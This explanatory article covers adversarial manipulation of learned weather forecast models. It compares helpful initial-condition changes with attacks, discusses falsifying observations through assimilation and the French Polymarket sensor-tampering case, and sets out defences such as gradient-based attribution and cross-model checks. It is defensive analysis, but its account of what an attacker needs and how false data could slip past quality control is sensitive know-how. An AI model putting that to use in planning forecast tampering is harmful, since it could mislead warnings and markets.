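Neither size nor lead time separates helpful changes from attacks. Imgrund and colleagues' changes were smaller on average than the helpful ones, and Whittaker and Di Luca's were much larger. Lead times overlap less than sizes do, mainly because the attack studies tested only short forecasts. Only half of these studies ran their changes in another model, and none used a fully physics-based one.

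### What each side needs to know

The largest practical difference is that a helpful change requires more information than an attack. Improving a forecast as Vonich and Hakim did requires knowing the weather of the following days, which is what the forecast is supposed to predict. An attacker only needs to choose a target.

The toy atmosphere, where one pattern grows 32-fold in five days, illustrates the difference. Suppose the real weather is equally likely to be 16 units above or 16 units below the control forecast. Adding 0.5 units of the pattern to the initial condition raises the forecast by 16 units.

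- Someone who knows that the weather will be 16 units higher can remove the error completely.
- Someone who doesn't know, and guesses, ends up with an error of either 0 or 32 units. The average squared error is (0² + 32²)/2 = 512, compared with 16² = 256 for the unaltered forecast, so guessing doubles it.
- Someone who wants the forecast to be 16 units higher succeeds every time, whatever the weather does.

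An attacker with a copy of the model can also check the result immediately by running the altered forecast, while a forecaster correcting the initial condition has to wait for the weather to find out whether the correction helped. The attacker may have more freedom too, because many different false forecasts could serve the same purpose, whereas an accurate forecast has to match the weather that actually happens. For example, a trader who wants a frost scare doesn't need the forecast to show a particular temperature at every farm.

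Forecasters can still improve initial conditions through data assimilation, but only as far as the available observations allow.

Attackers also face limits. They can only aim for an outcome that the model can be made to forecast, and with only 12 hours left, Hakim and Agrawal's program could no longer divert Fiona. An attacker also needs a good estimate of the current initial condition, because the actual one isn't available until the weather service finishes its analysis. Imgrund and colleagues argue that a short forecast from earlier data would be good enough. GenCast works in 12-hour steps and needs two input states, so this forecast would have to cover the next 12 to 24 hours, and today's models are very accurate over that range.

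## What stands between these experiments and a manipulated public forecast?

The published attacks show how learned models respond to an altered initial condition, but not how anyone would get it into a weather service's forecast. The experiments take four things for granted that a real manipulator would have to obtain:

- Control of the grid. An optimization for GraphCast adjusts about 10.8 million values in two atmospheric states. Arif and colleagues present their attack as one on sensor data, but in the experiment they change the finished ERA5 grid.
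- The exact model. The attacks use the weights of the model they target. ECMWF and NOAA both updated their operational models in 2026, so a change computed with an older version would have to transfer to the newer one.
- The analysis, before the forecast starts. A learned model runs in minutes, which leaves little time to compute a change once the analysis is ready. A manipulator would have to work from a prediction of the analysis, as Imgrund and colleagues propose.
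- An undisturbed path to the public. In the experiments, the model's output is the final result. A public warning normally also depends on other models and on a forecaster.

Control of the grid is probably the hardest of these to get. Weather services secure, validate and monitor the data that go into a forecast, so an attacker would typically have to breach hardware, data transmissions or software centres to change them, according to *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper for ECMWF (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026). ECMWF also divides its network into security zones and controls the traffic between them.

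An intruder who could rewrite the analysis might also be able to rewrite the finished forecast, without calculating any gradients. Altering the analysis would mainly help hide the tampering, because the model would generate the weather leading up to the false event and the forecast maps would be consistent with each other.

The model itself is much easier to obtain. Mahendran and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that an attacker knows everything about a model, because most leading models are public. For example, *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (Adamov, Fuhrer and colleagues, 2026) used published weights for GraphCast, SFNO, Aurora and the AIFS. Some releases are less convenient. Vonich and Hakim point out that the official version of Pangu-Weather runs forecasts but doesn't calculate gradients.

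Mahendran and colleagues also argue that similar attacks on physics-based models are impractical because finding the right change would take too much time and computing. That argument is weaker than it used to be, because Hoffman and colleagues steered simulated hurricanes with 4D-Var two decades ago and a version of the physics-based model WRF now supports backpropagation.

### From a false observation to a false analysis

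An outsider might find it easier to falsify an observation than to break into a forecasting centre. But the false observation would have to go through quality control and data assimilation, which compare it with a short forecast and other reports.

Suppose the true temperature is 10 °C, the background is also 10 °C with a typical error of 1 K, and a thermometer has a typical error of 0.5 K. The thermometer and the background should usually differ by about

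√(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.1 K

A false reading of 16 °C differs from the background by more than five times that, so a quality check would normally reject it, but one of 13 °C might pass. If it were the only report, it would get 80% of the weight and warm the analysis by 2.4 K. With genuine readings from four nearby thermometers, its weight would fall to 4/21, or 19%, and it would warm the analysis by about 0.6 K.

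Later observations would reduce the error further. If a single untampered thermometer reported at the next analysis, the background would get only 20% of the weight, so about a fifth of the false warming would remain. Weather services issue new forecasts several times a day, and a false storm would have to reappear in each one, or forecasters would see it vanish.

For small changes that pass quality control, the effect of the observations on the analysis is approximately

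δx = K δy

where δy is the change to the observations and δx is the resulting change to the analysis. The matrix K contains the weights that the assimilation gives to each observation at each grid point. The attack experiments choose δx freely. Someone who falsifies observations can choose only a few entries of δy, and K determines what happens on the grid. K depends on the expected errors, on the other observations and, in 4D-Var, on the day's weather, so an outsider wouldn't know it exactly.

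The assimilation may produce a change of the right size in the wrong pattern. If the forecast still responds in proportion to the change, one that has a correlation of only 0.3 with the optimized pattern will have about 30% of the effect of an optimized change of the same size. But a manipulator may not need that exact pattern. Isaksen and colleagues found that very different changes to the initial condition could improve a forecast about equally, and the same may be true of changes that make it worse.

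Assimilation can also make a false report look more natural, because it spreads the influence of each report to nearby places and related variables. *A unified neural background-error covariance model* (2025) isolates this effect by giving a learned assimilation scheme a single observation, once in the middle latitudes and once in the tropics. The scheme adjusted the surrounding atmosphere in a physically consistent way. A false report that passes quality control could likewise become a smooth, balanced change, which might persist longer than noise added directly to the grid.

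No published study appears to have run falsified observations through a weather service's full assimilation system. The closest test is in *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*. The researchers invented a sparse set of temperature observations about 5.5 km above sea level over the Tibetan Plateau for 15 March 2023 and used Aurora to assimilate them, with targets 5 K colder, 5 K warmer and neutral.

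The analysis became colder or warmer as expected, roughly in proportion to the size of the target, even at grid points without an observation. The differences weakened over the next ten days but kept opposite signs in the cold and warm versions, and the two versions led to distinct forecasts.

Invented observations can change a learned model's forecast through assimilation. But the experiment was meant to show that the method responds to observations, not to evade quality control or produce a particular event. A coordinated shift of 5 K across a region would also be easy to notice if untampered instruments were reporting there.

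### The comparison with a single satellite

Imgrund and colleagues compare their attack to tampering with data from one weather satellite. Forecasts use data from nearly a hundred satellites operated by different countries, so the comparison suggests many governments could carry out such an attack. Mahendran and colleagues also think it conceivable that a state would manipulate its own weather satellites.

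Imgrund and colleagues put the change at less than 0.1% of the measurements. This figure seems to describe the amount of noise, not the share of measurements altered, because producing false extremes of wind and temperature took about 0.08% more noise. The attack can spread that noise over any places and variables, whereas falsifying 0.1% of the measurements would mean changing only a few values, perhaps by a lot. Even if both added the same total noise, they could lead to very different analyses.

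The argument from a satellite to a false forecast has several steps, and the experiments cover only the last two.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Someone controls the data from one satellite | Assumed |
| The false data pass quality control | Assumed |
| Assimilation turns them into the required pattern on the grid | Assumed |
| That pattern makes GenCast forecast a false extreme | Tested |
| The change is hard to distinguish from normal noise on the grid | Tested with a check on total variance |

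The third step is especially doubtful. The attack can change every variable on the grid directly, but satellites mostly measure radiation, and the assimilation estimates temperature and humidity from it. Other satellites observe the same air, and weather services estimate and subtract each instrument's persistent bias. Still, one satellite may produce a very large number of readings over much of the globe, and small errors coordinated across them could be harder to catch than a single extreme value. A weather service could test this on a research copy of its system.

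### Forecasting directly from observations

The assimilation step may not always be there. The operational AIFS still depends on 4D-Var, but ECMWF aims to develop a purely learned system that works from observations. The reason, according to its workshop slides, is that better initial conditions could extend useful forecasts by four to five days, compared with one to two days for a better model.

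ECMWF's main candidate is GraphDOP, the network behind the AI-DOP prototype. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared GraphDOP's forecasts for June 2022 with those of the physics-based IFS at the same resolution, measuring both against observations. Over the northern middle and high latitudes, GraphDOP's initial error in temperature two metres above the ground was 1.8 K, compared with 2.4 K for the IFS, and its error stayed lower until day four. Its errors for near-ground wind were lower for all ten days.

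Higher in the atmosphere, GraphDOP and the IFS were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which the IFS did better. GraphDOP's errors were also larger in winter. It is therefore competitive for some forecasts but cannot yet fully replace the IFS.

Allen, Markou and colleagues pursued the same idea in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*. Their system, Aardvark Weather, replaces the whole process from observations to local forecasts with neural networks.

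A model like GraphDOP doesn't explicitly weigh each report against a background, so a false report may go through one fewer check. Weather services can still screen observations before the model uses them, and the network may learn to discount reports that disagree with their neighbours if its training data includes faulty instruments. There seem to be no published tests of GraphDOP or Aardvark with deliberately falsified observations. ECMWF lists better quality control of observations as part of its ongoing work on the direct approach.

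In these models, gradients also run from the forecast to individual observations, without a separate assimilation system in between. This makes it easier for a weather service to see what a forecast depends on. Anyone with a copy of the model would also be less uncertain about K.

### Ensembles, other models and forecasters

An ensemble offers limited protection because its members share most of their information. The 50 members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble have different starting states and random variations in the model physics, as Adamov and colleagues describe, but they all draw on the same observations. A false change in the analysis would therefore probably affect most of them. Small random differences are unlikely to cancel it, just as random changes didn't move Fiona's forecast track to the US coast.

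Learned models can make the problem worse. According to Adamov and colleagues, an ensemble made by varying only the starting state of a model without built-in randomness has too little spread, because the network turns similar inputs into nearly identical outputs. A false event could then appear in almost every member and look nearly certain. GenCast adds its own randomness, but Imgrund and colleagues' attack still shifted the median of five forecasts.

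Other models are a better check, though how much they help depends on where the false data enter.

| Where false data enter | Quality control applies | Same centre's physics-based forecast | Other centres' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned model's copy of the analysis | No | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| The centre's analysis | No | Affected | Unaffected |
| An observation that centres share | Yes | Affected | Affected, perhaps differently |

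In the first case, the physics-based forecast would start from the correct analysis and probably wouldn't contain the false event. In the last case, every centre could receive the same false observation, but each would use its own assimilation system to weigh it against its own background forecast.

Two models often respond differently to the same altered starting state. Initial conditions optimized for GraphCast lost much of their benefit in Pangu-Weather, and the attack that removed rain from GenCast's forecasts was about half as effective in GraphCast. Mahendran and colleagues argue that a change small enough to pass as noise might distort one model's forecast but not those of several models at once.

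However, most learned models are trained on ERA5 and may share faults, so a second one might not reveal a change that exploits them. A public model also offers less protection than a private one, because a manipulator could test the change on it too. A physics-based model is a more independent check, especially if it starts from another centre's analysis. But the FuXi changes that also grew in WRF suggest that a change that makes physical sense could steer a physics-based model as well.

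Forecasters can compare all these forecasts with the latest observations. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that a meteorologist could easily notice an unrestricted attack from how the weather fields diverge. A false storm several days away would be harder to rule out. A real extreme event may first appear in only one model, so forecasters can't dismiss every outlier.

Some users may also act before a forecaster has looked at the forecast. ECMWF runs the AIFS alongside its physics-based system, but the AIFS forecasts come out earlier because the model is so fast, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. An automated energy trading program could respond to a false forecast before the physics-based one was available to check it against, so damage might be done even if no public warning followed. Mahendran and colleagues consider financial gain as one possible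 motive, since forecasts affect agriculture, energy and commodity markets.

### Reported tampering

As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of anyone steering an operational forecast by altering a learned model's initial condition. Mahendran and colleagues also knew of no such attacks outside theoretical work when they finished their white paper in February 2026. The lack of reports is only moderately reassuring, because a forecast steered by a well-hidden change could look like an ordinary bad forecast.

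People have interfered with weather data in simpler ways. Arif and colleagues describe a 2014 attack that compromised four NOAA websites and temporarily disrupted the supply of satellite images. The attack didn't steer a forecast toward a chosen outcome.

A more recent case concerns a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader on the betting platform Polymarket made thousands of dollars from an unusual temperature spike. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports that users bet successfully on unexpected spikes twice in April 2026.

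Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that Météo-France, the French weather service, examined the sensor data, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. The bets depended on the recorded temperature, so anyone who tampered with the sensor didn't need to change a forecast. If the suspicions are correct, the case shows that betting can motivate tampering and that a single instrument may be much easier to reach than a forecasting centre. It doesn't show that one false reading could steer a global forecast.

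### Using the gradients for protection

The gradients that show how to steer a forecast can also show which observations it depends on. The remains of Hurricane Martin reached Ireland on 8 November 2022. In *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) calculated how GraphDOP's forecasts of surface pressure over Ireland that day depended on satellite readings sensitive to water vapour. For the one-day forecast, the most influential readings were slightly west of Ireland, near the storm. For the two- and three-day forecasts, they were farther west, around the low-pressure systems over the Atlantic.

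This calculation doesn't require knowing the later weather, so forecasters could use it before issuing a warning. If the prediction of a surprising storm depended mainly on a few readings, they could check the instruments and rerun the forecast without those readings. Weather services already do something similar in observing system experiments, which leave out part of the data to measure how much it improves forecasts. But a forecast that depends on one instrument may still be right, because that instrument may be the only one that observed a developing storm.

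Laloyaux and colleagues also estimated how much each observation reduced or increased the forecast error. The method first estimates how the error e changes when the forecast starts from the analysis xₐ instead of the background x_b:

e(xₐ) − e(x_b) ≈ (xₐ − x_b)ᵀ [M_bᵀC(M(x_b) − x_ref) + MₐᵀC(M(xₐ) − x_ref)]

- M(x) is the forecast from the state x, and x_ref is the state against which it is scored.
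- M_bᵀ and Mₐᵀ carry the errors of the two forecasts back to the initial condition, as an adjoint does.
- C sets how much each kind of error counts.

For a simple example, suppose the forecast doubles a single starting value, C is 1 and the correct result is 22. A background of 10 gives a forecast of 20 and a squared error of 4. An analysis of 10.8 gives 21.6 and a squared error of 0.16. The formula gives the same reduction:

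0.8 × [2 × (20 − 22) + 2 × (21.6 − 22)] = −3.84

The observations caused the change from 10 to 10.8, so the method can attribute a share of that change to each observation. An instrument that repeatedly makes forecasts worse would then stand out, whether the cause was tampering or an ordinary fault. Because x_ref describes the weather on the day being forecast, this check works only after that day's weather is known.

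For most learned models, linking a forecast to individual observations is harder. The AIFS starts from a gridded analysis, so its gradients stop there and don't reach the observations behind it. Sarah Dance of the University of Reading notes that it isn't yet clear how to measure the effect of particular observations on how learned models train or start their forecasts. Mahendran and colleagues add that small input changes can completely alter some explanations of a model's output while barely affecting the output itself. Forecasters can therefore use a map of influential observations to decide where to look, but not to prove that the data are sound.

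Training a weather model to resist attacks is also difficult. Developers of image recognition systems can add altered pictures, correctly labeled, to the training data. But small changes in the real atmosphere sometimes lead to very different weather, so a model that ignored them would forecast less well. Mahendran and colleagues recommend this kind of training only where a model reacts strongly to a change that should have little effect.

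Forecasters could also vary the model slightly. Adamov and colleagues made ensembles from existing models by adding small random changes to their weights, about 1% in the version they chose for GraphCast. These ensembles needed no retraining, but at ten days they were somewhat less skilful than ensembles from models trained for the purpose. A false event that relied on the exact weights might disappear in such an ensemble, although the researchers didn't test this.

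Forecasters can also run the suspicious initial condition in a second model, or run the same model from another centre's analysis. Vonich and Hakim cite earlier studies that exchanged analyses to find the source of forecast errors. If an event disappears when the analysis changes, forecasters should look for a problem in the observations or the assimilation. If it disappears when only the model changes, it may depend on a peculiarity of the first model. A real storm can also disappear from the forecast in either test, so forecasters should check the data before deciding whether to withdraw a warning.
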